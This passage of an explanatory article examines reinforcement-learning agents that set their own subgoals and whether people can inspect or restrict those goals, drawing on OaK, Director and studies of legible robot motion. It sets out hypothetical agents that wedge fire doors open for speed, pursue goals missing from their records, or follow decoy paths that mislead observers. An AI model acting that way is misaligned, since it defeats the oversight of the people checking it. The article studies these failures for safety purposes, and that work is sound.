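# Inspecting and constraining the goals that reinforcement-learning agents set for themselves

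## Agents that set their own goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers decide what earns the reward. Some agents also set their own intermediate goals, called subgoals. They pick one, learn to reach it, and then pick another. Researchers have worked on such agents for decades, mostly because subgoals help with long tasks where simpler agents make no progress. Subgoals also raise a safety question, because no designer wrote them. If the agent records each subgoal, people might read the record, forbid some subgoals, approve others, and check the resulting behaviours. How well this works depends on how closely the record matches the goals the agent actually pursues.

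### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels through an office building might start in the mailroom, four doorways and about 200 small movements from the desk it needs to reach.

The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, including where it stands, whether it holds a parcel and which doors are open. An *action* is one small movement, such as rolling forward half a metre or turning left. After each action the robot is in a new state and receives a number, the *reward*. The designers have set the reward to 1 when the parcel lands on the right desk and to 0 at every other moment. The robot sees each reward only when it receives it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a traditional setup the agent has no access to the function that produces the rewards.

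The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to pick an action in each state. The robot learns by changing its policy to earn more reward. Most methods also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward will follow from a state. Designers usually discount delayed reward by multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a delivery 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its full reward, and one ten steps away for about 90%. A well-trained value function therefore rises as the robot nears the desk, so the robot can navigate by moving towards higher values.

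### Why a distant reward calls for subgoals

At first the robot has no useful values to follow, so it moves more or less at random. It gets no signal, and so learns nothing about deliveries, until a parcel happens to land on the desk. If random movement takes it through the right doorway one time in ten, it will get through all four in a row about once in 10,000 attempts.

If the robot instead treats each doorway as a goal and rewards itself for getting there, it finds the first doorway by chance after about ten attempts, practises until it can reach it reliably, and then starts looking for the second from there. It gets through all four after about forty attempts, plus the practice. The figures are invented, but subgoals help in large part because the robot adds up the attempts for each doorway instead of multiplying the odds.

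Reasoning in terms of doorways also helps the robot learn faster from its successes. In the simplest methods, the first delivery changes the value of only the last state before the desk. The second delivery changes the value of the state before that, and so on, so the reward takes some 200 deliveries to affect the value of the mailroom. Better methods carry the reward's effect back several steps at a time. An agent that reasons in terms of doorways has only five stretches to cover, so the reward affects the mailroom's value after about five deliveries.

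In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that studies this, and count both of these gains among its main benefits, along with transfer and better planning. A robot that has learned to get through doorways in one building can reuse that skill in the next. A robot that plans from doorway to doorway also makes fewer predictions than one that plans in half-metre steps, so it accumulates fewer errors.

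A policy that uses only the small movements can always represent the best possible behaviour, so subgoals never improve what an agent could do in principle, and they can limit it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent a lot of learning but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Dividing a task in a way that fits the environment badly can also make learning slower than not dividing it at all. The delivery example assumed that the robot already knew that doorways were the states worth aiming for. An agent that has to discover this needs more computation and often more trial and error. According to the survey, it is still unclear what a good set of subgoals consists of.

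### The manager and the worker

The plainest design for an agent with subgoals has two levels. The upper part, the manager, chooses subgoals. The lower part, the worker, chooses the small movements. A delivery goes like this:

1. The manager looks at the state and picks a subgoal, say "be in the east doorway".
2. The worker receives the state and the subgoal, and acts step by step to bring the subgoal about.
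3. The worker stops when it gets there, or when a time limit runs out.
4. The manager looks at the new state and picks again.

The manager and the worker learn from different rewards. The manager learns from the designers' reward, added up over the time the worker spends on each subgoal, so it gradually comes to choose subgoals that lead to delivered parcels. The worker usually receives an internal reward for reaching whatever subgoal it is given, and nothing extra for deliveries. If the manager chose the broom cupboard, the worker would learn to reach it as it would any other subgoal.

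Training the manager and worker together is difficult. Early on, the manager may choose a sensible goal, such as a doorway, and learn to avoid it because the worker fails to reach it, even though the worker could reach it with more training. But unlike a single policy that maps states directly to movements, this arrangement requires the manager to pass a signal to the worker. This matters a great deal for inspection because the signal could serve as a record of what the agent is trying to do.

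Agents can record a subgoal in one of three places. The policy of a *goal-conditioned agent* takes a goal as an input alongside the state. The agent holds the subgoal in a *goal vector*, a list of numbers such as the coordinates of a doorway. Other agents are built from *options*, learned behaviours that each have a policy and a rule for when to stop. They hold the subgoal in the *termination set*, the states in which the behaviour stops. An agent can also record the subgoal in a *general value function*, which predicts how much of a chosen signal, such as light on a sensor or distance covered, will accumulate under a given policy and stopping rule. The choice of signal indicates what the behaviour is for.

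### Who builds these agents, and why

One group of researchers comes from developmental robotics, which tries to model how children learn. Children spend much of their time on problems that no adult set them. Colas and colleagues describe how this tradition merged with deep reinforcement learning, and they call agents that invent and pursue their own goals *autotelic* (from the Greek for "self" and "end"). The aim is for these agents to learn a wide and growing range of skills. Engineers can't write a separate reward for every skill a robot might someday need, so the robot has to invent its own practice tasks.

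Colas and colleagues also contrast autotelic agents with ordinary multi-goal training, in which the experimenter sets the goals and supplies a reward function for each. An autotelic agent has to represent its goals, generate them, and judge its own progress towards them. An engineer can often turn an agent with externally set goals into an autotelic one just by moving the goal generator inside it.

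Not every self-motivated agent has goals in this sense. Some receive an internal reward for novelty or surprise, for instance when their predictions turn out wrong. Colas and colleagues put these in a separate family because the agents do not represent goals. A delivery robot of this type might spend an afternoon by the lifts without having the lifts stored as a target in its memory.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning, the second tradition, is more practical. Its researchers mostly use subgoals to speed up learning on long tasks.

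The third project, an architecture called OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), goes furthest. It was proposed by Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. He wants an agent to start with nothing specific to its world built in and to learn everything from experience. His abstract, published with a recording of his talk in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), lists three distinguishing features. All of the agent's parts learn continually. Each learned weight in the network has its own learning rate, which the agent also tunes by experience. The agent keeps building new abstractions in a cycle: it constructs a feature of the state, poses a subproblem based on that feature, learns an option that solves the subproblem, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model.

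In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to get one of them to make its sound again. "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in," he said, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He made the point more strongly two months later at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China, where he spoke of handing the power to define subproblems entirely to the agent, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

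### What the designers did not write

The delivery robot's designers specified only a reward for each parcel delivered to the right desk. They did not specify "be in the east doorway" or any other subgoal the manager may come to favour. If a fire door on the route swings shut and slows the robot, "fire door wedged open" becomes an excellent subgoal, because it leads to more parcels per hour and the reward does not penalise it.

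This is partly the old problem of a badly written reward, and the designers could have included a penalty for wedging doors. But subgoals add two difficulties. First, the worker receives an internal reward for reaching the subgoal, so it learns wedging doors as a skill that it can reuse in other buildings and on other tasks, where the original reason may not apply. This kind of reuse is the transfer that makes subgoals attractive. Second, the designers would have to think of the fire door in advance, which is hard when the method is meant to find useful targets that they did not think of.

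The difficulty would also never end with an OaK agent, because the agent would keep creating subproblems throughout its life, including after deployment. Someone who checked every subgoal at deployment would miss those created later.

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could give people a workable interface for keeping agents aligned with human intentions. The forces at a robot's joints mean little to an onlooker, but a person could easily follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and step in to correct it. The researchers illustrate this with a robot-navigation example but no experiment, and they acknowledge that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret. The example is also persuasive partly because its subgoals have English names, whereas a subgoal that an agent has made up is more likely to be a row of numbers.

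It is an open question whether people can tell what an agent is pursuing more easily from a recorded subgoal than from a policy with no recorded goal. Three safety proposals depend on the answer: restricting the subgoals an agent may set, requiring human approval for new ones, and auditing the behaviours it has discovered.

### How far the work has come by late 2026

OaK remains a research programme. Sutton presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, and NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* gives the talk's subtitle as "A Vision of SuperIntelligence from Experience". At MIT he said that he could not show large-scale examples, mainly because the architecture needs reliable continual learning and "we don't have it yet". Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills or the ability to pick up new ones. 胡 reported that in July Sutton again said OaK could not be implemented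 immediately, and that he thought human-level AI was perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

That same month he left the startup Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The lab hopes one day to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Its first research post addresses a problem much more basic than subgoals. It presents a learning algorithm, NetworkIDBD, that picks out the predictive signals in a noisy stream where standard methods absorb the noise too, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

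The two founders acknowledged the gap in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton claimed that no existing agent learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself, which is a more defensible claim because other researchers do learn models that predict the next second or millisecond. Continual deep learning is step two of their twelve-step research plan, and they hope to have a new generation of it "in the next couple years". Getting the abstractions right takes up the second half of the plan. The founders would have every reason to show off a working agent if they had one, so their statements are good evidence that no full-scale OaK agent existed by the summer of 2026. Nobody has therefore been able to test whether people can inspect or constrain one, and the evidence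 has to come from smaller, mostly older systems that contain some of the same parts.

The strongest systems in use are language-model agents. In these, a large language model already trained on an enormous body of text works through a task in a loop by running code, searching or calling other software. Sutton's main complaint about them is that their weights never change while they work. Javed allowed for exceptions, such as the coding tool Cursor, which updates some of its models on data pooled from many users.

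Language-model agents set subgoals too, and some recent designs openly borrow from reinforcement learning. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, an algorithm that starts with a target goal and a set of options. When every option for that goal has been tried enough and none succeeds often enough, the algorithm prompts a language model for a precondition, something that should be true first, and adds a new option based on it. For the delivery robot, the precondition might be that the door to the east wing is open. Like OaK, AgentOWL pairs options with a model of what they do. But its new subgoals come from a language model trained on human writing, while Sutton wants to leave out human knowledge.

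*LAGO* (October 2026) is closer to the manager-worker design. A "meta-agent" splits a user's task into sub-tasks and hands each one to a sub-agent, which is either new or drawn from a growing library. Each sub-agent has a written specification of its role, goal and permitted tools, along with a stopping condition and a verifier that checks whether its result is valid. A written goal is far easier to read than a vector, but a sub-agent could produce a valid result while also pursuing other goals.

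## What makes a goal legible

Roboticists have long worked on a simpler version of this problem, in which a person near a robot tries to work out what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa proposed a mathematical model of this inference in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Dragan and Srinivasa gave a fuller account in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), where they call a robot's motion legible if an observer can tell early and confidently which goal it is heading for. In symbols, behaviour is legible if it makes P(true goal | behaviour) high, where P is the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal after watching its behaviour.

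The observer gets this probability from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is how likely the path would be if the robot had that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate the likelihood by assuming that people expect robots to move efficiently. They give each path a penalty, such as its length, and the path's probability falls exponentially as the penalty rises. The path so far therefore counts in favour of a goal if the robot could continue to that goal without having wasted much effort.

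The usual legibility score, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates, averages the probability that an observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement, with extra weight on the beginning. In an invented example, a delivery robot crosses a lobby towards the right-hand one of two neighbouring doorways. If it rolls straight ahead, an observer might give the correct doorway probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 at three successive moments. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the path scores about 0.62. If the robot veers right at the start, its route is longer but makes its goal clearer, and the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0, for a score of about 0.88.

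### Predictable, explicable, transparent

The robot that veers right is more legible but less *predictable*. Predictability involves the opposite inference, in which an observer who already knows the goal anticipates the path. Dragan and Srinivasa treat the most efficient path as the most predictable. Their experiments with novice users confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. When the robot exaggerated its motion too much, people became confused and less confident about what it was doing, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far it could stray from the expected path.

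Researchers who study planning use slightly different definitions. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, and *predictable* if the observer can tell how the robot will finish it. (Dragan and Srinivasa's "predictable" is thus closer to "explicable" here.) One of their examples is a robot that takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. But once the robot has started on it, there may be only one way to finish, which makes the rest of the route predictable.

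"Transparency" is the loosest of these words. Chakraborti and colleagues treat transparent planning as another name for legible planning. Others use the word to mean openness about how a system works, which doesn't guarantee legibility. A company could publish all of its robot's code, and a visitor in the corridor still might not know where the robot is going.

### A goal missing from the list

These definitions assume that the observer chooses from a list of possible goals that includes the true one. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the mailroom and turns right. The observer considers two goals, the east doorway and the lifts, and gives each a prior of 0.5. A robot bound for the doorway would turn right with probability 0.6, and a robot bound for the lifts with probability 0.2. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.30 for the doorway and 0.10 for the lifts, so the doorway's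 posterior probability is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Suppose the observer now adds a missing goal, "wedge the fire door open", with a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.6. The other two priors drop to 0.4 each. The products become 0.24 for the doorway, 0.08 for the lifts and 0.12 for the fire door. The doorway's share falls to 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55, even though the robot has done nothing different.

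Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help. If the robot rolls past the turning for the lifts, the first observer becomes certain that its goal is the doorway. The second observer's confidence in that goal reaches two thirds and stays there for as long as the robot would move the same way to reach either the doorway or the fire door.

A short list of candidate goals can also make an observer confident in a goal that barely fits the robot's behaviour. Say the robot stops and pushes a box against the fire door, which would happen one time in 1,000 if its goal were the doorway and one time in 10,000 if its goal were the lifts. With only those two goals on the list, and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the doorway a probability of 91%. The rule only compares the goals with each other, so this probability doesn't show the observer that both explain the behaviour very poorly.

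Researchers in goal recognition, who build programs to infer goals from behaviour, usually accept that these programs can only choose from a known list of goals. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) acknowledges that the standard definition of the task assumes one of the listed goals explains the observations, and *GRAIL* (2026) still describes a closed, known set of goals as standard.

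Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what happens when the assumption fails and the true goal is not on the list. They simulated a robot in a small world with two goals and one obstacle, removed the true goal from the list, and gave each program the other goal plus two that lay off the robot's path. OWR, an existing program that runs a separate tracking filter for each candidate, ended up assigning at least 90% probability to a wrong goal in all 200 episodes. Their own program, WoRD, did so in 3%. That figure makes WoRD look somewhat better than it is, because on average it still gave its top candidate 80%, when an even split among the three wrong goals would have given each 33%.

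People may be less trusting than these programs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, showed online participants a map of an office where a robot might be fetching coffee or mail. They told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and added a plant and a rubbish bin to the map. One group saw the robot go so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail. On the older theory this path is highly legible, because coffee is the only listed goal left. But 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was after neither. In a second group, which saw the robot take an ordinary route to the coffee, 28 of 31 got the goal right. No group saw the odd path without the hint and the added objects, so it's unclear how much of the suspicion came from the path alone.

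Sreedharan and colleagues model this suspicion by adding an "unknown" hypothesis, under which every possible behaviour has the same small likelihood. It gains probability when none of the listed goals fits well. This would help with the robot pushing a box, but it would do little about a robot whose goal is to wedge the fire door if it has so far moved exactly like one going to the doorway, because that listed goal already fits. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead has the observer generate candidate goals along the way and filter them with Bayes' rule. This can handle a very large or infinite range of goals, though a goal that the observer never generates still gets no probability.

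An agent could also exploit how an observer infers its goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes paths that head for a decoy before curving towards the real goal, so the observer quickly makes a confident wrong guess. As Sreedharan and colleagues note, a person watching can't tell whether the behaviour is leading them to a true conclusion or a false one.

### From behaviour to records

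If an agent records its subgoal, an inspector may not have to guess it. She could read "fire door wedged open" before the robot reached the door, even if she had never thought of that goal herself. Looking inside the agent is also closer to what reinforcement-learning researchers usually mean by interpretability. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) contrasts that kind of expert inspection with the situation of someone who works beside a robot and has no time to inspect it.

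The robotics definition doesn't carry over directly, because a record isn't behaviour. The argument that an explicit goal is more legible than an implicit one needs four premises:

1. The record is *located*: it has a known place in the agent.
2. It is *readable*: people understand what it contains.
3. It is *faithful*: what it contains governs the agent's behaviour.
4. It is *complete*: no other goal governs the agent's behaviour.

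If all four premises hold, someone who reads the record knows what goal the agent is pursuing. None of the legibility studies above tests this argument, because they all concern what an observer can infer from behaviour. A robot can satisfy any three of the premises and fail the other, as the invented cases below show.

Before the robot moves, the inspector can test whether its subgoal can be located. Using only the code and the network's wiring, she names the variable that will hold the subgoal. She then checks that a new value appears there each time the manager makes a choice.

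A robot could have no manager, just one large network in which two of a million internal numbers happen to be the map coordinates of the next doorway. Those coordinates would be the robot's only goal, and changing them would change its course. Anyone who found the two numbers could look them up on a floor plan, but nobody knows which two they are. Researchers had to do a similar search for the goal inside a network trained to solve mazes.

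**Readable.** To test this, the inspector shows other people a record, without any footage of the robot, and asks them to describe the situation that would satisfy it. She then has them sort a mixed set of situations into those that satisfy the goal and those that don't, and compares their answers with the internal reward the agent uses to judge success. The set should include some odd situations. If she offered only the east doorway and the lifts, people could score well by guessing, and she would repeat the mistake of the short list.

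A robot could fail this test if its goal is a vector of 64 numbers that it learned for itself. The inspector knows where the vector is, replacing it sends the robot somewhere else, and no other goal affects the robot's behavior. But to a person, the vector for the doorway looks much like the vector for the broom cupboard. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) warns that the internal representations that learning systems develop may not translate directly into human vocabulary. Some agents can decode their vectors into pictures, but then the inspector has to check the decoder too.

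A record of a goal is **faithful** if the agent acts on it. The record and the behaviour might agree by coincidence, so the inspector has to change the record and see whether the behaviour follows. If a manager sets goals for a worker, for example, she stops the manager from choosing, replaces "east doorway" with "west doorway", leaves everything else alone and lets the worker run. The new destination should be one the worker has reached before. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the worker ignored the record or lacked the skill to get there. She should also repeat the test from many starting points, since a worker might follow the record in the lobby but not in the corridors.

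Suppose that nearly every trip during training went through the east doorway. The worker may have learned to follow the right-hand wall, which leads there, and to ignore its goal input. The record gives the east doorway's coordinates in plain figures, and the robot arrives there. The worker is following a habit rather than a rival goal, and in a different corridor it would follow the wall into a cupboard. When the inspector changes the recorded goal to "west doorway", the robot still goes east.

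Anschel and Keren had a comparable problem with WoRD, which infers goals but doesn't pursue them. They designed it to rely on a learned model of how agents move towards each goal, but when they trained the whole network at once, it could learn to bypass that model and fit the observations directly. They dealt with this by training the model first, on its own. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a network may not use a component as its designers intended.

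To check whether the record is **complete**, the inspector leaves it alone and varies everything else. She opens and closes doors, moves furniture, and sends people down the corridor, looking for anything the robot regularly brings about that the recorded goal doesn't explain. For example, if the robot keeps taking a ten-step detour on its way to the east doorway, and the detour doesn't help it get there, it may be pursuing something else.

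Suppose the worker received a small bonus for speed during training and learned to wedge the fire door open on every trip. The subgoal is recorded in the expected place, in plain coordinates. When the inspector changes it from east to west, the robot goes west, so the record passes the faithfulness test, but the robot still wedges the fire door open on the way. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly observe that an agent following an explicable plan could achieve the goal its observer expects, by the expected behaviour, while really doing something else.

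Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish, because the inspector has to show that the agent has no goal other than the recorded one. She can't test every situation, and an unlisted goal may affect behaviour only in one she didn't try. Such a goal can mislead her as it misled the observer in the corridor. She can read the recorded goal instead of guessing it, but she still has to think of what other goals the agent might have.

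### What the architecture settles

The architecture by itself guarantees only one of the four premises, that the record is located. Designers decide which input carries the manager's choice to the worker, and that input stays in the same place whatever the agent learns. The same is true of an option's stopping rule and of the signal that a general value function adds up. An inspector can find all three in the code before training begins.

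Whether the recorded goals affect the worker's behavior also depends on training. The worker's policy has the form action = f(state, goal), but a function of that form can ignore the goal entirely. If training reduced every weight on the goal input to zero, the network diagram would look the same, but the recorded goals would have no effect on the worker's actions. The worker can also learn extra goals through the state input. If it can see the fire door, it can learn to act on it whatever subgoal it receives.

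Designers can help make goals legible by defining subgoals as map coordinates. People can then at least tell which place a record refers to, but the agent can no longer invent goals that aren't places. Designers can also reward the worker for reaching the subgoal it was given and vary those subgoals widely, so that it gets less reward during training if it ignores the record. Even then, the worker might not follow the record in a building it has never seen. Designers can also limit what the worker senses. A worker that can't detect whether the fire door is open would find it hard to learn to keep the door open, but it would also have trouble stopping when the door is shut.

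## Goal vectors in goal-conditioned agents

An inspector can easily locate a goal-conditioned agent's goal vector, but the vector alone doesn't tell her what the agent is after. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

The *encoding* z is the list of numbers that the policy receives. The *goal-achievement function* R takes a state and returns a number that measures how well that state meets the goal. The agent uses this number as its internal reward.

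Suppose the delivery robot's goal vector is (12, 4), and the inspector knows that these are metres on the floor plan. She can find the spot, which is in the east doorway, but she can't tell what would count as success there. Colas and colleagues describe one common design:

R(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and 0 otherwise

Here φ selects some features of the state s, D measures how far they are from the encoding, and ε is the tolerance. The same vector, (12, 4), can encode different goals depending on φ and ε. If φ selects the robot's position and ε is half a metre, the robot has to stand in the doorway. If ε is three metres, it can succeed from the next room. If φ selects the parcel's position instead, the robot can throw the parcel into the doorway and drive off.

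Some encodings are even less informative. An agent that chooses among five objectives might record its choice as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which means only that the third of five reward functions applies. Anyone inspecting the vector would have to look up that function to learn anything about the goal.

She can read R in the code if the designers wrote it by hand, but if the agent learned φ or the whole of R, she has a second network to interpret. Colas and colleagues add that the policy gives a goal meaning too, because it determines how the agent pursues that goal. For the robot that always follows the right-hand wall, R still defines "west doorway" correctly, but the robot behaves as if the goal were "east doorway".

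### From coordinates to learned vectors

Encodings differ in how precisely a reader can tell which situations would satisfy them. Coordinates on a known map are the clearest.

A goal can also be expressed with *predicates*, statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the parcel is on the desk". It can combine several of them, as in "the parcel is on the desk and the fire door is shut". People can understand such a goal only if they know what each predicate stands for. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) presents Latplan, a system that learns its own predicates from unlabelled pairs of images. In one example it has 200 predicates, named z0 to z199, and a goal is a list that begins "z3 and not z7". The logic is clear, but nobody can tell what the goal is until Latplan turns it back into an image.

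Natural language can express far more goals than either and is easier to read, but it is vaguer. Colas and colleagues give examples such as "sort objects by size" and "put the cylinder in the drawer". Some agents learn R for such sentences as a classifier, a network that decides whether a state fits the sentence. If the classifier accepts a cylinder balanced on the edge of the drawer, the agent's goal includes that outcome, even if a reader would say the cylinder isn't in the drawer.

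Learned goal vectors are the hardest to interpret, but designers who use them don't have to decide in advance which features of the world the agent may have goals about.

### How Director sets a goal

The best-developed attempt to make learned goal vectors viewable is Director, a manager-worker agent that Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, trained on camera images. They call its decisions interpretable because it can turn its goals into pictures. It works as follows:

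1. A *world model* compresses what the agent has seen so far into a *model state* of 1,024 numbers. It also predicts how this state will change after each action, so that the manager and worker can practise on imagined experience. During training, one of its networks, the image decoder, learns to reconstruct the camera image from the model state.
2. A *goal autoencoder* compresses model states further, into a code of eight symbols with eight possible values each. That allows 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, codes. It also learns to expand a code back into 1,024 numbers.
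3. Every eight steps, the *manager* picks a code, and the autoencoder expands it into a goal vector.
4. At each step, the *worker* receives the current model state and the goal vector, and picks an action.

The manager learns from the task reward and from an exploration bonus with a tenth of the weight. The bonus is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is higher for unfamiliar states, so the manager earns a larger bonus when it sends the worker somewhere new.

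The worker, in the standard version, learns only from how closely the next model state s matches the goal vector g. Hafner and colleagues call this the max-cosine reward:

r = (g · s) / m², where m is the length of g or of s, whichever is greater

The reward equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer. A perfect match gives a reward of 1. A state that points in the right direction but has half the goal's length gives 0.5, and so does a state of the right length that points 60 degrees away. The worker receives more reward the closer it gets to the goal, until the manager replaces that goal. There is no threshold at which the goal counts as reached, as there is when the delivery robot reaches a doorway.

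A person can see a goal by running the goal vector through the world model's image decoder. The worker receives only the vector's 1,024 numbers, not the decoded image.

### What the pictures showed

In the hardest tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to find an object in a maze and earned a reward only while touching it. Director learned to do this in all four mazes, while Dreamer, a similar agent without a manager, succeeded only in the smallest.

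The decoded goals from one of the middle-sized mazes are easy to follow. The manager's first goal was a view of the purple wall in the middle of the maze. Once the robot got there, the goal became a view of the reward object, and then of the brown wall behind it, which led the robot to step onto the object.

Crafter is a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The goal pictures in this game showed an inventory with more wood, then a pickaxe and a sword. As night fell and monsters were about to appear, the pictures showed a cave or a small island where the player could hide.

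For Walker, a simulated two-legged body that has to walk, the pictures showed it leaning forward with both feet off the ground while the pattern on the floor shifted. The manager left the leg movements to the worker. In the video game Pong, the manager set a higher score as the goal.

An inspector can easily read the Pong goal but learns almost nothing new from it. She already knew that the agent's goal was to score points, and the picture doesn't show how it will score them. A delivery robot with the subgoal "a higher count of delivered parcels" might still wedge the fire door open to achieve it.

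Hafner and colleagues conclude that Director chooses meaningful goals in all these settings. They interpreted the pictures themselves, already knowing the tasks. They report no test of whether other people could use the pictures to tell what would satisfy a goal or predict what the worker would do.

### What the pictures leave out

Director's goals are easy to locate because a known variable holds the goal vector and the manager updates it on a fixed schedule. The other three legibility tests give less clear-cut results.

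A still picture can't show speed. Hafner and colleagues think the manager in Walker probably also includes a high forward velocity in its goals, but they inferred this from the fact that model states can contain velocities and couldn't see it in the pictures. If the delivery robot's goal picture showed it in the east doorway, an inspector wouldn't know whether the goal was to stop there or drive through at full speed.

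The pictures also include details that may not have affected the manager's choice. A Director goal is a complete model state, so the decoded picture shows the walls, the lighting and anything else in view. In a task where the agent collects balloons in an arena, the worker reached the balloons regardless of the wall textures, but someone looking at the goal pictures would have no reason to discount the walls. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future agents could use masks to let the manager specify only the parts of the state that currently matter.

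The goal vector may already work a little like a mask. Suppose a model state had just two numbers and the goal was (3, 0). The reward would be 8.4 / 9, or about 0.93, for both (2.8, 0) and (2.8, 1). The zero in the goal cancels the second number, as long as the state vector is no longer than the goal vector. If the reward depended on ordinary distance instead, the second state would score worse, because it is about 1.02 away from the goal and the first is only 0.2 away. When Hafner and colleagues tried a distance-based reward, Director did substantially worse, and they suspect that this is why. If they are right, some parts of a goal vector leave the state unconstrained, but the image decoder still fills in every pixel, so someone looking at the image can't tell which parts those are.

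There is decent indirect evidence that the goals are faithful. The standard worker receives no task reward, so the manager couldn't steer it through a maze if it ignored its goal vectors. Hafner and colleagues don't report the direct test of overwriting the manager's goal and checking whether the worker changes course.

The picture can be misleading even if the worker follows the vector faithfully. When Director controlled a simulated humanoid, the goal pictures showed a stretched-out pose with open arms, but the worker moved the body forward quickly with energetic jumps. The vector may have contained a forward velocity that the picture couldn't show, or the manager may have learned that setting this pose as the goal made the worker jump.

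The record of goal vectors is clearly incomplete for a second version of Director, whose worker also learns from the task reward, weighted half as much as the goal reward. This version matched Dreamer on standard benchmarks, where the default version had lagged behind. Designers therefore have a practical reason to give the worker an aim that doesn't appear in its goal vector. An inspector who knew about the task reward could allow for it, but still couldn't tell from the record whether the worker was pursuing the goal or the task.

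### Tying the numbers to things people can name

Researchers can also make a learned vector readable by training each number in it to track something people can name, which is the aim of *disentangled* encodings. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), people compare two camera images and answer questions such as which one shows the door open wider. A network learns from the answers to use a separate number for each factor, such as the door's angle or the position of the robot's gripper. The user lists the factors that matter, and the agent practises on goals it draws from the range of those factors.

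The researchers then checked whether the goal numbers matched what the agent did. They set the goal of a simulated robot arm, which had learned to push a blue object around a table, to values across a grid and recorded where the object ended up each time. This comes close to the overwriting test that Director lacks.

With only the blue object on the table, the correlations between the goal numbers and the object's final position were 0.95 in one direction and 0.94 in the other. With two more objects in the way, they fell to 0.78 and 0.89. The comparison agent, SkewFit, learned its goal encoding without such labels. Its correlations in the harder task were only 0.44 and 0.38, even though the researchers picked the numbers in its vectors that best matched the object's position. The margins of error on those two correlations are larger than the correlations themselves, so the size of SkewFit's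 disadvantage is very uncertain.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out errors, since it could be perfect even if the arm always left the object ten centimetres too far to the left. This check covered only the blue object, so the arm could have pushed the other two anywhere without affecting the result. Unlike Director's pictures, which include details that may not matter to the agent, these short vectors leave out anything the user didn't list, including side effects.

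The method needs fairly few labels. In a simulated scene with three objects, about 1,000 comparisons were enough for each number in the encoding to correlate with its factor at roughly 0.8 or better. With 5% of the answers deliberately made wrong, the correlations stayed at around 0.8, but with 10% wrong they fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. On photographs of a real robot arm with five blocks, the correlations were between about 0.52 and 0.75. The photograph test covered only the encoding, not a policy that uses it.

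The people give all their answers before the agent starts practising, and the researchers acknowledge that the encoding may not carry over to situations the agent meets later. Such a failure would be a serious problem for a lifelong learner like OaK.

### Goals in plain English

In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues built an agent whose manager gives its worker instructions in ordinary English. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and must get a golden apple from behind a gate. To open the gate, it has to find an object of the right colour and place it on a sensor.

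The researchers first had people play in pairs, with one typing instructions and the other carrying them out. The worker learned to imitate the players who carried out instructions. The researchers then froze the worker, so it stopped learning. The manager issued a new instruction every eight steps. It learned from the task reward and by imitating the players who typed.

Freezing the worker protects the meaning of the instructions. If the manager and worker had both kept learning from reward, they could have developed a private code in which "pick up the key" meant "turn left". A frozen worker keeps responding to sentences the way it learned to from people. The manager could still exploit the worker's quirks. If the worker tended to veer left whenever it received "go to the blue box", the manager could learn from reward to use that sentence whenever it needed a left turn.

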